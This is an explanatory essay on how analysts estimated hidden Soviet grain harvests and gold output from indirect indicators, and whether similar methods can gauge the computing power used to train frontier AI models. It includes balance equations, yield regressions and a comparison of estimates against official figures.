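# Estimating secret output from indirect indicators: Soviet grain and gold, and the computing power behind frontier AI

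## What was secret, and what outsiders could see

The Soviet Union was among the world's largest producers of grain and gold, and for most of its history its government hid, delayed or inflated the figures for both. Foreign governments and traders needed those figures, so analysts in Washington and London estimated them from things that Moscow could not easily hide, such as the weather over Ukraine, purchases of American wheat and sales of gold in Zurich. Some of the true figures came out later, so the estimates can be checked against them, which is rarely possible with estimates of secrets.

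The companies that build the most advanced AI systems now keep secret how much computation they use to train each model. Outsiders estimate it from chip sales, electricity supply and spending on cloud computing. This looks similar to the problem of estimating Soviet grain and gold output. Does the Soviet record show that indirect indicators can measure training compute?

### Some vocabulary

An *indicator* is an observable quantity used to estimate a hidden one. For example, the number of coats on the rack at a winter party is an indicator of how many guests are in the next room.

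A *conversion ratio* is the number that turns the indicator into the hidden quantity. A driver whose car burns seven liters of fuel per hundred kilometers can use that figure to turn fuel receipts into a distance. If the car spent half the winter idling in traffic, the distance will be wrong even if the receipts are accurate. Flynn's *Estimating Soviet Gold Production*, a CIA case study from the 1970s, describes how analysts estimated how much ore a new gold plant at Muruntau, in Uzbekistan, could process. They could see the plant's circular settling tanks in overhead photographs, and American engineers told them that such a plant needs about four square feet of tank for each ton of ore per day. To get from ore to gold, they needed further ratios for the richness of the ore and the share of the gold that the plant recovered.

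A *stock* is an amount held at one moment, such as a gold reserve or the grain in a granary. A *flow* is an amount produced or moved over a period, such as a year's mining or a year's harvest. A stock cannot be calculated from a single flow. To work out someone's bank balance from their salary, for example, you also need to know the starting balance and what the person has spent since.

A *90% interval* is the range that an estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. A plumber who quotes "two to five hours" as a 90% interval expects to be inside the range on nine jobs out of ten, so one job that takes six hours doesn't show that the plumber's intervals are too narrow. If half the jobs overrun, they are too narrow, but finding this out requires comparing many quotes with the hours actually worked.

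### Grain

Soviet farms sent lengthy statistical reports up a chain of offices to Moscow, and the final harvest total was too high, for reasons that changed over time. Under Stalin, officials reported the crop as it stood in the field, before harvesting losses. Georgy Malenkov, who headed the government after Stalin's death, condemned the practice in August 1953, and for some years the statistics purported to show the "barn harvest", meaning grain after cleaning and drying. In April 1958, the Central Statistical Administration issued an instruction that apparently changed the method again, but the West never received a copy, despite asking for one.

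According to the CIA's *Possible Revision of Soviet Grain Statistics* (1965), Moscow had most likely begun to publish *bunker weight*, the weight of grain as it leaves the harvester, including moisture, dirt and weeds. The agency believed that this was 10 to 15 percent more than the barn harvest. In an essay for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the historian James David (2024) gives a somewhat smaller gap, writing that analysts thought the barn harvest was 8 to 11 percent below bunker weight. A reported 100 tons therefore meant roughly 85 to 92 tons of usable grain. Soviet farm managers knew this, and one state farm director asked "Whom are we deceiving?" in a newspaper in February 1965.

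Many officials also padded their reports. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader until 1964, had pushed them into pledges they could not meet and let them know that their careers depended on meeting them. Padding is harder to correct for than bunker weight. A laboratory can measure the water in a sample of wheat, but the amount of padding depended on how frightened or ambitious each official was.

The figures were also late. The statistical yearbook for 1963 appeared in February 1965, and the authorities withheld the harvest figures for 1981 to 1985 until 1986. Other grain figures never appeared. David reports that the authorities treated as state secrets how they divided grain among its uses, how much the government held in reserve, and how much spoiled or disappeared in transport and storage. The USSR Council of Ministers' *List of Information Comprising State Secrets* (1947) puts reserves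 of "state materials and provisions" under military information, alongside troop numbers and mobilization plans. So an outsider with a perfect estimate of the harvest would still not have known how much grain the country had.

Two American agencies, the CIA and the Department of Agriculture, did most of the estimating. A 1954 directive gave the CIA the main responsibility for economic intelligence on the Soviet bloc outside military matters. Its Office of Research and Reports, which became the Office of Economic Research in 1967, had a branch of agronomists and other specialists who studied foreign farming. The CIA's reports were mostly classified. The Department of Agriculture gathered its information openly and published its conclusions. The analysts used translations of Soviet newspapers and broadcasts, weather data, and the accounts of Westerners who had seen the fields. Such visits were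 impossible until Moscow relaxed its travel restrictions in the mid-1950s. From the 1970s the analysts also had satellite images.

The estimates mattered because a bad Soviet harvest could raise food prices in other countries. After the poor crop of 1972, Soviet buyers bought record amounts of grain abroad, about two-thirds of it from the United States, and spread out their purchases to avoid alerting the market. American prices for wheat and wheat products later rose sharply, and the Nixon administration took the blame. The National Security Council ordered a study of how to forecast Soviet harvests and imports better. When the harvest failed again in 1975, Time (1975) reported that Soviet purchases were "jarring world markets and causing political turmoil in the U.S." Partly because of estimates of the Soviet crop, President Ford's administration suspended grain sales until the two countries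 had signed an agreement to protect the American market.

### Gold

Gold was a better-kept secret than grain. Outsiders at least had an official grain figure to dispute, but the government published no gold output by weight after 1927, according to the CIA's *Production, Reserves, and Exports of Soviet Gold* (1957). During the 1930s it did release year-to-year percentage changes, which outsiders could use to estimate later output from the 1927 figure. Those percentages covered only Glavzoloto, the main state gold trust. The government kept secret the existence of a second large producer, Dalstroy, which mined gold in northeast Siberia with forced labor. After the war, almost no information was available. The CIA suspected that embarrassment was one motive for the secrecy, since it believed output had never regained its prewar level.

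The law was another reason for silence. The decree of June 1947, which the newspaper *Izvestia* printed in full, made it a crime to disclose the state of the country's foreign exchange reserves, or where and how the government kept and moved its precious metals. It also covered geological resources, and anything about industry, farming or trade that the Council of Ministers chose to declare secret. The printed list does not name gold output, but Flynn describes the decree, as amended in 1958, as forbidding disclosure of actual and planned gold output, the capacity of plants and the size of deposits, with harsh criminal penalties. Presumably either the amendment or the open-ended clause on industry brought gold output under the decree.

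The decree could not cover the moment when Soviet gold reached a foreign buyer, and the government needed foreign buyers. The rouble was a purely internal currency that nobody could redeem for gold or legally take out of the country. Imports from the West therefore required *hard currency*, meaning money accepted in world trade, which the government could earn through exports, borrow, or raise by selling gold. It sold the gold mainly in London and Zurich. According to a later CIA account of the bullion market, Swiss banks handled almost all of the Soviet Union's gold transactions, and three of them dominated the Zurich trade.

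That made the gold business a source of estimates. Consolidated Gold Fields, a British mining company, published an annual review of the world market, and *Soviet Union Gold Production By Ion Exchange* (1981), a short paper for American mining engineers, draws on it for information about Soviet production. Newspapers and trade journals also used the review's sales figures, as in The Northern Miner's *Communist bloc boosts sales of gold to West* (1987). The CIA's economic offices made their own estimates, which the United States government adopted as its official position. Dealers could see the gold that Moscow sold, but not the stock in its vaults. The CIA called any estimate of that stock "tenuous" because it was uncertain about both the movements of gold and the output.

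Lenders cared most about that stock. The historian Grebenyuk points out that gold could guarantee foreign loans, and the CIA thought a large reserve helped persuade hesitant Western businessmen that the Soviet state could pay its debts. Flynn expected gold from Muruntau to help pay for imported grain. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the International Monetary Fund demanded to see the new Russian government's secret data on gold mining as a condition of any agreement, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia to Show IMF Secret Gold Data*.

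### Computing power

*Compute* is the amount of calculation that a computer system can do, or has done. The word covers both a capacity and a total, which have different units.

The unit for the total is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The usual unit for capacity is the *H100-equivalent*, the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A chip twice as fast counts as two. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry, put the world's total AI computing capacity at around 20 million H100-equivalents.

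At its peak, an H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format common in training. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take one H100 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, while a hundred thousand H100s could finish it in under twelve days. Real runs take longer because chips never work at their peak speed throughout. The hundred thousand chips are a stock, and the 10^26 FLOP are a flow over those twelve days. Outsiders who count a company's chips can estimate how much computing it could have done, but not how much it did or for what purpose.

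AI companies use computing power for several purposes. *Training* produces a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers in response to data. *Inference* runs a finished model for users, for example to answer a question or write a program. *Research* includes experiments, small trial models and abandoned attempts. The *final training run* is the training that produces the released model, not counting the experiments before it, and its size in FLOP is what most people mean when they ask how much compute a model took. The same chips can serve all of these purposes, so outsiders cannot work out a company's largest training run from its total compute alone, just as they could not tell from the size of the Soviet harvest how much grain went to cattle.

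AI companies stay silent about their computing power for commercial reasons, not because a decree requires it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Its prospectus warned investors that these suppliers may "gain insight" into its compute needs and use what they learn against it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

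The annual *Foundation Model Transparency Index* is a rough measure of how much AI developers disclose. The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The drop may overstate how much companies' behavior changed, since the 2025 edition used new criteria and included companies such as DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Training compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the entire industry as opaque about training compute, and notes that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

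Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose their finances. Forlini reports that Anthropic's prospectus, public since October 26, 2026, shows compute costs of $5.6 billion in the second quarter of the year and future commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion for compute and infrastructure. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, disclosed what they spend on compute for research and development, in which Epoch AI includes both experiments and final training runs. Sometimes the information comes from the other party to a deal. A filing by SpaceX, which rents computing power to Anthropic, revealed payments of nearly $1.25 billion a month, and an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the figures to Techopedia. Western analysts similarly learned about Soviet gold from its buyers.

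These are sums of money, though, and none shows how many FLOP went into a named model. Outsiders' figures for one training run by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, differed tenfold, from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The article calls the higher figure dubious.

Epoch AI does much of the public estimating. It keeps databases of who buys AI chips, who owns them and who uses them. To estimate who uses them, it combines company filings, financial analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centers. It also uses what developers disclose about their electric power, although only OpenAI has published its capacity over time in that form, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Some of the estimates have wide 90% intervals. The interval for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 runs from about 1.0 million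 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Google owns a very large number of chips, and Epoch AI is unsure how many go to DeepMind rather than to cloud customers or Google's other AI products.

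## Can grain imports reveal the size of a harvest?

Grain imports alone cannot reveal the size of a Soviet harvest. The Soviet Union bought large amounts of foreign grain after the bad harvests of 1963, 1972 and 1975, and foreign sellers' records made these imports much easier to document than anything that happened on a Soviet farm. But imports filled the gap between how much grain the country grew and how much its government wanted, and the amount the government wanted changed a great deal between 1963 and 1985.

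### The balance equation

All the grain that a country grows or buys in a year has to go somewhere. People and animals eat it, farmers sow it, factories use it, some of it rots, some goes abroad, and whatever remains goes into storage. The *balance equation* is the accounting rule that supply equals use plus exports plus the change in stocks. Supply is the harvest plus imports, so:

harvest = domestic use + exports + change in stocks − imports

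The change in stocks is negative in a year when the country draws down its granaries. A harvest figure calculated this way is a *residual estimate*, meaning one found by subtracting known items from a total, so errors in any of them carry into the estimate.

Outsiders knew imports better than any other item in the equation. In *Soviet Grain Imports*, a study for the US Department of Agriculture, Volin and Walters (1965) call foreign trade figures the "sole exception" to the poor quality of Soviet grain statistics. Moscow published them many months late, but the exporting countries had their own. Recorded shipments of wheat and flour to the Soviet Union for the year from July 1963 came to 10.4 million tons, including 5.7 million from Canada and 1.8 million from the United States. Some of the grain that Moscow bought never reached a Soviet port. For example, Moscow sent Canadian wheat straight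 to Cuba. The equation still holds as long as the analyst counts such wheat as both an import and an export.

Domestic use was much harder to estimate. Volin and Walters assumed that each Soviet citizen ate 190 kilograms of wheat and rye a year, that 5 percent of the crop went to waste, and that farmers sowed 150 kilograms of wheat on each hectare. They acknowledged that other assumptions were possible, because the Soviet sources conflicted. They had no information about stocks.

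An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that a country uses 190 million tons of grain in a year, exports 5 million, draws down its stocks by 10 million and imports 25 million. Its harvest must have been 190 + 5 − 10 − 25 = 160 million tons. Now suppose that analysts know the imports and exports exactly, but that their figure for use could be off by 11 million tons and their figure for stocks by 15 million. If the two errors are independent, they will sometimes partly cancel, so the way to combine them is to add their squares and take the square root:

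√(11² + 15²) = √346 ≈ 19

The harvest is therefore 160 million tons, give or take about 19 million. If both errors were in the same direction, the estimate could be off by 26 million. Knowing the imports exactly barely reduces the error. An uncertainty of 3 million tons in imports would raise the combined error only from 18.6 million to 18.8 million.

An error of 19 million tons is large compared with how much Soviet harvests varied. The CIA's estimates of usable grain from the disastrous 1963 harvest and the record 1964 harvest differ by only 28 million tons.

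Grain stocks were particularly hard to estimate because errors build up from year to year. In a September 1963 memorandum, the CIA (1963) admitted that it could not produce "even speculative figures" on the Soviet stockpile. Without direct information, the agency could only add up each year's surplus or deficit, and it calculated that an error of 1 or 2 percent in either production or consumption would put the stockpile estimate off by 5 to 10 million tons after five years. The error could have been as large as the entire Soviet purchase then under way, about 10 million tons of wheat and flour. The CIA had predicted a mediocre harvest but conceded that it had not foreseen purchases on that scale.

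### Harvests and imports compared

The table below shows six harvests and the imports that followed them. The harvest figures are official ones from David and from Ennew's *A Model of Import Demand for Grain in the Soviet Union* (1986), except for 1972. The 1972 figure is the CIA's estimate of usable grain, so it is lower than an official figure would be. Import figures after the first two harvests come from the CIA's *Some Aspects of Recent Soviet Grain Purchases* (1972), and those after the 1972 harvest come from the CIA's *The Soviet Grain Situation in Fiscal Year 1974* (1973). Both CIA reports use years that run from July to June. The later import figures are David's.

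| Harvest | Size (million tons) | Imports that followed (million tons) | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 111 (failure) | 10.4 | Low reserves after several mediocre crops |
| 1964 | 152 (record) | 3.0 | Depleted stocks |
| 1972 | 134 usable (poor) | 26 | Rapid growth in livestock feed |
| 1975 | Steep fall | Nearly 26 | Herds shrank despite the imports |
| 1978 | 237 (record) | Still substantial | Demand above even a record crop |
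| 1984 | 173 (poor) | Almost 55 (record) | Strong demand for food at low fixed prices |

The 1984 harvest was about 21 million tons larger than the record harvest of 1964, yet the imports that followed it were roughly eighteen times those that followed the 1964 harvest. A crop large enough to leave a surplus of sorts in the 1960s fell seriously short of needs twenty years later.

Whether grain imports rose or fell between 1963 and 1964 depends on how one counts years. David reports that imports rose from almost 4 percent of the grain supply in 1963 to almost 6 percent in 1964, despite the record crop, and concludes that demand still exceeded production. Calendar-year figures in a NATO paper also show a rise, from over 3 million tons to about 7.3 million. But much of the grain Moscow bought in the autumn of 1963 arrived in 1964, so a calendar year combines the effects of two harvests. When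 years are counted from July to June, imports fell by more than two-thirds after the good crop.

The 1972 memorandum has similar figures for ten consecutive harvests, and they support the indicator better than the table above does. The two worst harvests, 92 million tons of usable grain in 1963 and 100 million in 1965, each led to about 10 million tons of imports. After every other harvest up to 1970, imports stayed below 6 million tons. Someone who saw only the import figures for the 1960s could have identified the two worst harvests.

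Imports would not have ranked the other years' harvests correctly, though. They rose from 2.6 million tons after the 1967 crop to 3.2 million after the 1970 crop, even though the later crop was 28 million tons bigger. The 1971 crop was almost as large as the 1970 crop, but imports more than doubled, to 7.8 million tons.

### Why similar harvests led to different imports

The main reason was meat. Under Stalin and Khrushchev, farm policy aimed to produce enough calories, and after a bad harvest farms slaughtered the animals they could not feed. That reduced the demand for grain, so part of the shortage never showed up in imports. According to Ennew, the government unofficially ended the policy of slaughter in 1965 to protect the herds, and made the change official in 1971. Leonid Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev, wanted Soviet citizens to eat more meat, and his government was willing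 to import feed to keep the animals alive.

Soviet livestock ate one-third of all grain in 1966 and almost half in 1970, according to David. The CIA estimated in 1973 that animals were eating 20 to 25 million tons a year more than they had five years earlier, nearly as much as all the grain imported in 1972–73. After the 1975 crop failure, the government imported nearly 26 million tons and still had to reduce the herds, so the imports understated the shortage.

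Grain reserves could hide a shortage for a year or two, or make one seem to last longer than it did. The CIA estimated that the government released 9 million tons of wheat from its reserves in 1969 to feed animals in 1970. According to the CIA's *The Soviet Grain Supply, 1971*, this seriously depleted the reserves of bread grain, and Moscow contracted for up to 4 million tons of foreign wheat despite good crops. The CIA's *Some Implications of the Inadequate Soviet Wheat Harvests* estimates that Moscow also spent about $200 million on foreign wheat in the 1964 crop year, although the harvest was above average. Volin and Walters calculated that the 1964 crop of wheat and rye exceeded the year's needs by only 4 to 5 million tons, which was probably too little to refill the granaries.

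Some imports had little to do with the harvest. The Soviet Far East was so far from the main grain regions that it had bought foreign wheat for years, and Volin and Walters thought that most of the 1.3 million tons Australia sold in 1964–65 was going there. Moscow also had commitments to Eastern Europe and other client states, usually 7 to 9 million tons a year, which it could meet with either its own grain or foreign grain.

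Port capacity limited how much grain the Soviet Union could import. In 1972 the CIA thought that Soviet ports could handle 30 to 36 million tons of grain a year, comfortably more than the country was buying. If the shortage had been much worse, imports would have stopped rising at that limit even as the shortage grew. The limit must have risen considerably by 1985, given that year's imports.

### Analysts usually started from the crop

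The CIA's grain analysts mostly estimated the Soviet crop from weather and other evidence, and predicted imports by comparing it with what the country needed. In the popular idea of economic intelligence, analysts do the reverse and deduce the harvest from purchases.

In the August 1972 memorandum, for example, the agency estimated the harvest from the weather. A January cold wave had destroyed one-third of the winter grain, and a summer drought had followed, so the agency estimated a harvest at least 16 million tons below the record crops of the previous two years. It then used this shortfall, along with export commitments and the growing demand for feed, to explain why Soviet buyers had already ordered 24.2 million tons of grain.

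Estimating the 1972 harvest from the first Soviet grain purchases would have misled the CIA, because those orders contained no information about it. By February 1972 Moscow had bought 3.5 million tons of Canadian wheat for the coming year, and the agency believed that Moscow had decided before the bad weather to keep buying on a large scale.

The size of the imports was also less clear at the time than it looks in the tables. According to a list of CIA reports attached to Marshall (1973), in *Soviet Grain, an Intelligence Failure?*, the agency had only unconfirmed reports of large American sales on July 19, 1972, and thought that imports might total 15 million tons. By August 10 it knew of contracts for 21.6 million tons, including some soybeans, and by late September confirmed grain purchases had reached almost 27 million tons. The sellers had records, but the U.S. government learned of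 the contracts after the companies had signed them.

This delay helps explain how purchases equal to more than one-fifth of the world's grain imports that year could catch the American market unprepared and push up wheat prices. Andrew Marshall of the National Security Council staff told Henry Kissinger that the main failure was poor communication. He thought that the key CIA analysts had estimated Soviet needs fairly accurately, but that their written reports lacked a clear warning and that the Department of Agriculture preferred its own sources. Marshall also faulted the department for missing a general increase in demand for American grain. That suggests Soviet buying was only part of the reason for the higher prices.

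In April 1973 the CIA published a full grain balance that used the harvest to estimate livestock feed. For the year to June 1973, the agency added a harvest of 134 million tons to imports of 26 million, for a supply of 160 million. It then subtracted 6 million for exports, 86.5 million for food, seed and industry, and 5 million for waste, and assumed that stocks had not changed. The remaining 62.5 million tons was its estimate of feed. To calculate the harvest instead, the analysts would have needed separate figures for feed and stocks, and they called their estimates of both "at best rough approximations".

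Even in this direction, the forecasts were imprecise. Assuming normal weather, the CIA projected a 1973 crop of about 152.5 million tons and needs of 165 to 170 million, so Moscow would have to import 12.5 to 17.5 million. But the agency gave the crop only a two-in-three chance of falling between 133 and 172 million tons. It warned that the country might need no imports, or far more than 17.5 million tons.

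### Equations that forecast imports

Economists tried to improve their estimates by studying the pattern of past years. According to Ennew, Padma Desai, an economist who specialized in the Soviet Union, compared two methods in *Estimates of Soviet grain imports in 1980-85* (1981). The balance method compares expected production and consumption, while the direct method fits an equation to past imports. Ennew thought the balance method too rigid because it assumes that the government automatically imports whatever is missing, and objected that neither method took account of how Soviet planners made decisions.

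Carson, Love and Keller-Griesmar (1984), in *The Soviet Grain Import Decision As a Short Term Control Problem*, describe Desai's direct equations, which she fitted to the years 1950 to 1979. In the simplest one, imports depend on the harvest, a steady trend over time, and a switch set to 0 before 1971 and 1 afterward. The switch allows for a change around 1971 in the level of imports that went with a given harvest. The other two equations replace the trend with meat production or the number of livestock. Carson and colleagues refitted the equations to the years 1956 to 1982 and found that they accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in net imports, as they had in Desai's work, but that their predictions became progressively worse from the mid-1970s on.

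Carson and colleagues raised the figure to over 90 percent by replacing the harvest with its shortfall against the official plan and adding the country's hard-currency earnings and the prices of wheat and soybeans. A 1 percent rise in hard-currency earnings went with a rise of 1.7 to 1.9 percent in net imports. In the two equations without special adjustments for unusual years, a 1 percent rise in the price of wheat went with a fall of about 2 percent in net imports, whereas Desai had found no clear effect of price. If Carson and colleagues were right, a jump in Soviet grain purchases could mean that higher oil prices had given Moscow more money to spend.

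One of their equations also includes an adjustment for the American embargo. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter cancelled contracts for 17 million tons of corn, wheat and soybeans, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Grain Embargo* (1981). He still allowed delivery of 8 million tons that the United States had already promised. Carson and colleagues estimated that the embargo reduced net imports by about 10 million tons. They added the adjustment after seeing that their other equations fitted that year badly, so the figure is rough. The reduction did not last, because the Soviet Union turned to Canada, Argentina and Australia.

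Estimating the harvest from imports would mean running such an equation backward. The coefficients reported by Carson and colleagues, which give the change in tons, imply that every 100 tons of shortfall added only about 20 tons of net imports. They concluded that the Soviet Union imported 58 to 75 percent of any shortfall, which would make this approach look fairly promising, but they appear to have misread their own results. Those percentages match the paper's elasticities, which give the percentage change in imports for a 1 percent change in the shortfall.

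The events of 1963 fit the lower figure better. Ennew calculates that the harvest that year was 36 million tons below trend, and imports over the next twelve months were 10.4 million tons. Reduced exports, smaller stocks and less feed must have covered much of the rest of the shortfall.

If a harvest shortfall of 100 tons leads to 20 tons of imports, each ton of imports implies a shortfall of about 5 tons, and any change in imports unrelated to the harvest causes an error five times as large in the harvest estimate. An analyst who did not know about the embargo would have seen imports 10 million tons lower than expected and concluded that the harvest was about 50 million tons larger than it was.

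### What imports alone could establish

A large purchase showed that Soviet leaders expected the crop and reserves together to fall short of what they wanted. In the 1960s, before demand for feed grew rapidly, purchases of 10 million tons were also good evidence of a very bad crop. Neither inference gives the size of the harvest in tons.

Imports could also show that an official harvest figure was too high. Volin and Walters calculated two balances for wheat and rye over the ten harvests from 1954 to 1963, with the same assumptions about consumption in both. One used the official harvest figures and the other used the Department of Agriculture's lower estimates. The official figures left 132 million tons unaccounted for, more than two years' needs, while the department's estimates left just over 5 million. A country with 132 million tons in store would hardly have spent gold and foreign currency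 on wheat, and Khrushchev himself said, "If we had the wheat we would not be buying it."

This is strong evidence against the official figures but weaker support for the department's. The leftover grain had to cover animal feed as well as stocks. The CIA thought that livestock were eating about 20 million tons of wheat a year in the early 1970s, and that the heavy feeding of 1970 was three times the normal rate. This implies a normal rate of roughly 7 million tons a year, or 70 million over ten years. If farms fed wheat at close to that rate in the 1950s, feed would account for about half of the official surplus, but it would push the department's balance tens of millions of tons below zero. That would mean the department's harvest estimates were too low or its consumption estimates were too high.

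The CIA's *Soviet Grain Imports Apparently Dictated by Depletion of State Reserves* (1963) also used the 1963 purchases to estimate the reserves. It starts from a remark by Brezhnev, then the Soviet president, that Moscow had decided to buy wheat instead of drawing on reserves that would last one or two years. The agency assumed that Brezhnev was describing the situation as favorably as he could, took 18 months as the maximum, and estimated the reserves at 7 to 11 million tons. This estimate relies heavily on one politician's remark. Anastas Mikoyan, another senior leader, said in Washington that there was almost no grain in stock, but he was discussing a purchase of American wheat at the time.

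The same memorandum contains evidence that the buyers themselves learned of the shortage late. Some time after mid-August 1963, Soviet negotiators agreed to buy 300,000 tons of Canadian wheat, an ordinary amount. Around the end of the month they reopened the talks and bought more than 6 million tons. The CIA concluded that the leadership had realized only in mid-August how bad the harvest was. Until then, an outsider watching Soviet purchases would have seen nothing unusual, because the buyers did not yet know they needed the grain.

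## How Soviet harvests were really estimated, and how accurate the estimates were

American analysts estimated a Soviet harvest by working out how much land was under grain and multiplying that area by the yield they expected per hectare. They made little use of Soviet grain purchases abroad.

### Area times yield

The calculation went region by region, because a drought in Kazakhstan could coincide with a fine season in Ukraine:

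harvest = (area₁ × yield₁) + (area₂ × yield₂) + ...

In October 1985, for example, the CIA expected Soviet farms to harvest grain from 119 million hectares (CIA, *USSR*, 1985). Its estimate of 200 million tons implied an average yield of about 1.68 tons per hectare.

Even while the Soviet government withheld its harvest totals, the Central Statistical Administration published figures on sown area and on the progress of planting and harvesting. This made area easier to estimate than yield, which was the main unknown.

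Multiplying area by yield also magnifies errors less than the balance equation does. If the area could be off by 2 percent and the yield by 5 percent, and the errors are independent, the harvest estimate could be off by √(2² + 5²) ≈ 5.4 percent, or about 10 million tons on a harvest of 190 million tons. In the earlier example of a harvest calculated from imports, the error was 12 percent.

To estimate yield, analysts used a *regression*, which is an equation fitted to data from past years. A simplified version for one region looks like this:

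yield = a + b × rainfall + c × temperature + d × year

The analysts choose a, b, c and d so that the equation fits past yields as closely as possible. The last term allows for gradual gains from fertilizer and machinery. Suppose a region normally yields 1.5 tons per hectare, and in past years every 10 millimeters of missing spring rain reduced the yield by 0.05 tons. If this spring's rainfall is 40 millimeters below normal, the expected yield is 1.3 tons per hectare. On 10 million hectares, that means 13 million tons of grain instead of 15 million.

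The Department of Agriculture (USDA) had a model of this general kind by January 1974, described in *A Preliminary Weather-Crop Yield Model for Soviet Grain* (Zabijaka 1974). The CIA developed its own, called UPSTREET, in the early 1970s. According to David, UPSTREET predicted the yield of each grain-growing region and estimated the national total. It produced its first estimates early in the growing season, and analysts could update them every ten days as new weather data arrived. In tests, its estimates of the total were off by 2 to 8 percent, a smaller error than with earlier methods. On a harvest of 190 million tons, that would be an error of 4 to 15 million tons.

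The updates mattered because much of the uncertainty was about future weather. The CIA projected the 1973 harvest from past trends in yield, and the range it gave a two-in-three chance of being right was almost 40 million tons wide. In October 1985, with that year's harvest nearly over, the agency gave a 90% interval only 20 million tons wide.

The 1985 estimate also shows how analysts calculated the grain lost to bad weather. A dry autumn and spring followed by drought in May had reduced the harvest in the Volga Valley and the North Caucasus by about 10 million tons. Hot, dry winds known as *sukhovey* reduced the harvest by another 6 million tons in Kazakhstan and the corn crop by about 1.5 million, and a hot spell in May reduced Ukraine's harvest by just over 1 million. Farmers had also harvested 4 million fewer hectares than usual, a loss of about 6 million tons at average yields. The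 CIA put the total loss at about 25 million tons.

A regression is less reliable when farming methods change. In 1985 Soviet farms began to use more pesticides, better seed and other Western practices on 17 million hectares of wheat. Soviet officials credited this program with 16 million extra tons of grain. The CIA's *USSR* (1986) put the net gain at probably no more than 5 million tons, because farms had taken resources from other fields. Weather data could not show which figure was right. For 1986 the agency added 10 to 15 million tons for the program and admitted this was only a rough estimate.

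### What travelers and satellites added

Analysts checked their calculations against what people had seen in the fields. These observations were useful but could mislead, since nobody could visit the whole country. In July 1954 agricultural attachés from the Moscow embassy saw drought in Ukraine and concluded that its crop would be about two-thirds of the postwar average. Ukraine did have a poorer harvest than the year before, but David notes that, according to official figures, the national total rose slightly because of good crops elsewhere.

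Weather data covered the whole country, but the early methods for using them were crude. In 1959 a new technique let the CIA predict a smaller crop as early as June. The agency later told the National Security Council to expect a fall of 25 to 35 percent from the excellent harvest of 1958. The official figures show a fall of 11 percent, and the CIA's later estimates show 20 percent.

Photographs could show crops directly and over wide areas. From 1965 the CIA tested aerial photography by flying U-2 aircraft over American wheat, rice and sugar fields whose yields it knew. It found that color film was best for judging crop health. Some HEXAGON reconnaissance satellites, which flew from 1971 to 1984, carried small amounts of color film. In 1972 NASA launched the first of its Landsat satellites, whose cameras also recorded infrared light. From 1974 the CIA appears to have used these images regularly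 for grain estimates.

Healthy plants reflect a lot of infrared light, which analysts displayed as red in their images. In the 1985 report, the CIA compared two of these images from the weeks when the grain was flowering, a period that largely determines how much it can yield. Fields in the Volga-Vyatka region were bright red, but the red was missing in part of Kazakhstan because the crops were short of water.

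After the harvest, analysts looked at the straw that combines had left in the fields, because a thick crop leaves more straw than a thin one. The CIA called straw "a generally reliable indicator of yields". Censors have blacked out how the agency observed it, but David thinks the censored parts of such reports probably concern reconnaissance satellites.

The analysts also read Soviet newspapers for euphemisms. According to the CIA's *Soviet Grain Crop Prospects* (1984), press reports that year described conditions in Kazakhstan as "extremely complicated", a phrase that often preceded news of a bad harvest. Earlier in the season the agency had thought a crop of 200 million tons possible if growing conditions improved. It estimated 185 million in September and 180 million in October, after the satellite images and other reports had led it to lower its figures for Kazakhstan and the Volga Valley.

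### NASA's wheat experiment

The CIA used satellite images mainly to judge the condition of crops. NASA wanted to know whether such images could also be used to measure how much land was planted with wheat, without help from the country growing it. It tested this between 1974 and 1978 in the Large Area Crop Inventory Experiment, which it ran with USDA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the American weather agency.

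The researchers took Landsat images of sample areas, each roughly 9 by 11 kilometers, and identified wheat by how the color of the fields changed over the season. They used these samples to estimate each region's wheat area, then multiplied it by a yield from weather equations like the one above. They aimed to come within 10 percent of a country's true production in nine years out of ten.

NASA's final estimate of the 1977 Soviet wheat crop was about 91 million tons, impressively close to the official figure of about 92 million. But one good year cannot show that a method will succeed in nine years out of ten.

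The CIA's estimate of the 1977 harvest was less accurate. Partway through the season, with satellite images and crop models available, it estimated the whole grain crop at 220 to 225 million tons. USDA's *USSR*, a May 1982 review of Soviet farming, gives the official total as 195.7 million. The two results are not directly comparable, since the CIA was estimating all grains, and well before the end of the season.

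### How close the estimates came

Moscow twice published harvest figures years late, after analysts had already made their own estimates. The first set, published in 1959, covered 1950 to 1957. The CIA compared it with the estimates it had made during each crop year, without satellites or UPSTREET. Seven of the eight estimates were within about 5 percent of the official figure. The exception was 1956, when the CIA estimated 115 million tons and the official figure was 128 million. The average error over the eight years was 3.4 percent. Some official information about harvests had come out earlier, so this was not a completely blind test.

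Moscow released the second set, covering 1981 to 1985, in 1986. The table below compares it with American estimates, in millions of tons. The official figures come from the CIA's December 1986 report. USDA's figure for 1982 comes from *USSR* (Byrne, Bickerton and colleagues, 1983), and its figure for 1984 comes from *An improved Soviet grain harvest was forecast* (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

| Harvest | CIA estimate | USDA estimate | Official figure |
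|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 158 (listed in October 1984) | 175 (October 1981), later 160 | 158.2 |
| 1982 | 180 (listed in October 1984) | 180 (May 1983) | 186.8 |
| 1983 | 195 (listed in October 1984) | – | 192.2 |
| 1984 | 180 (October 1984), also given as 178 | 170 (June 1985) | 172.6 |
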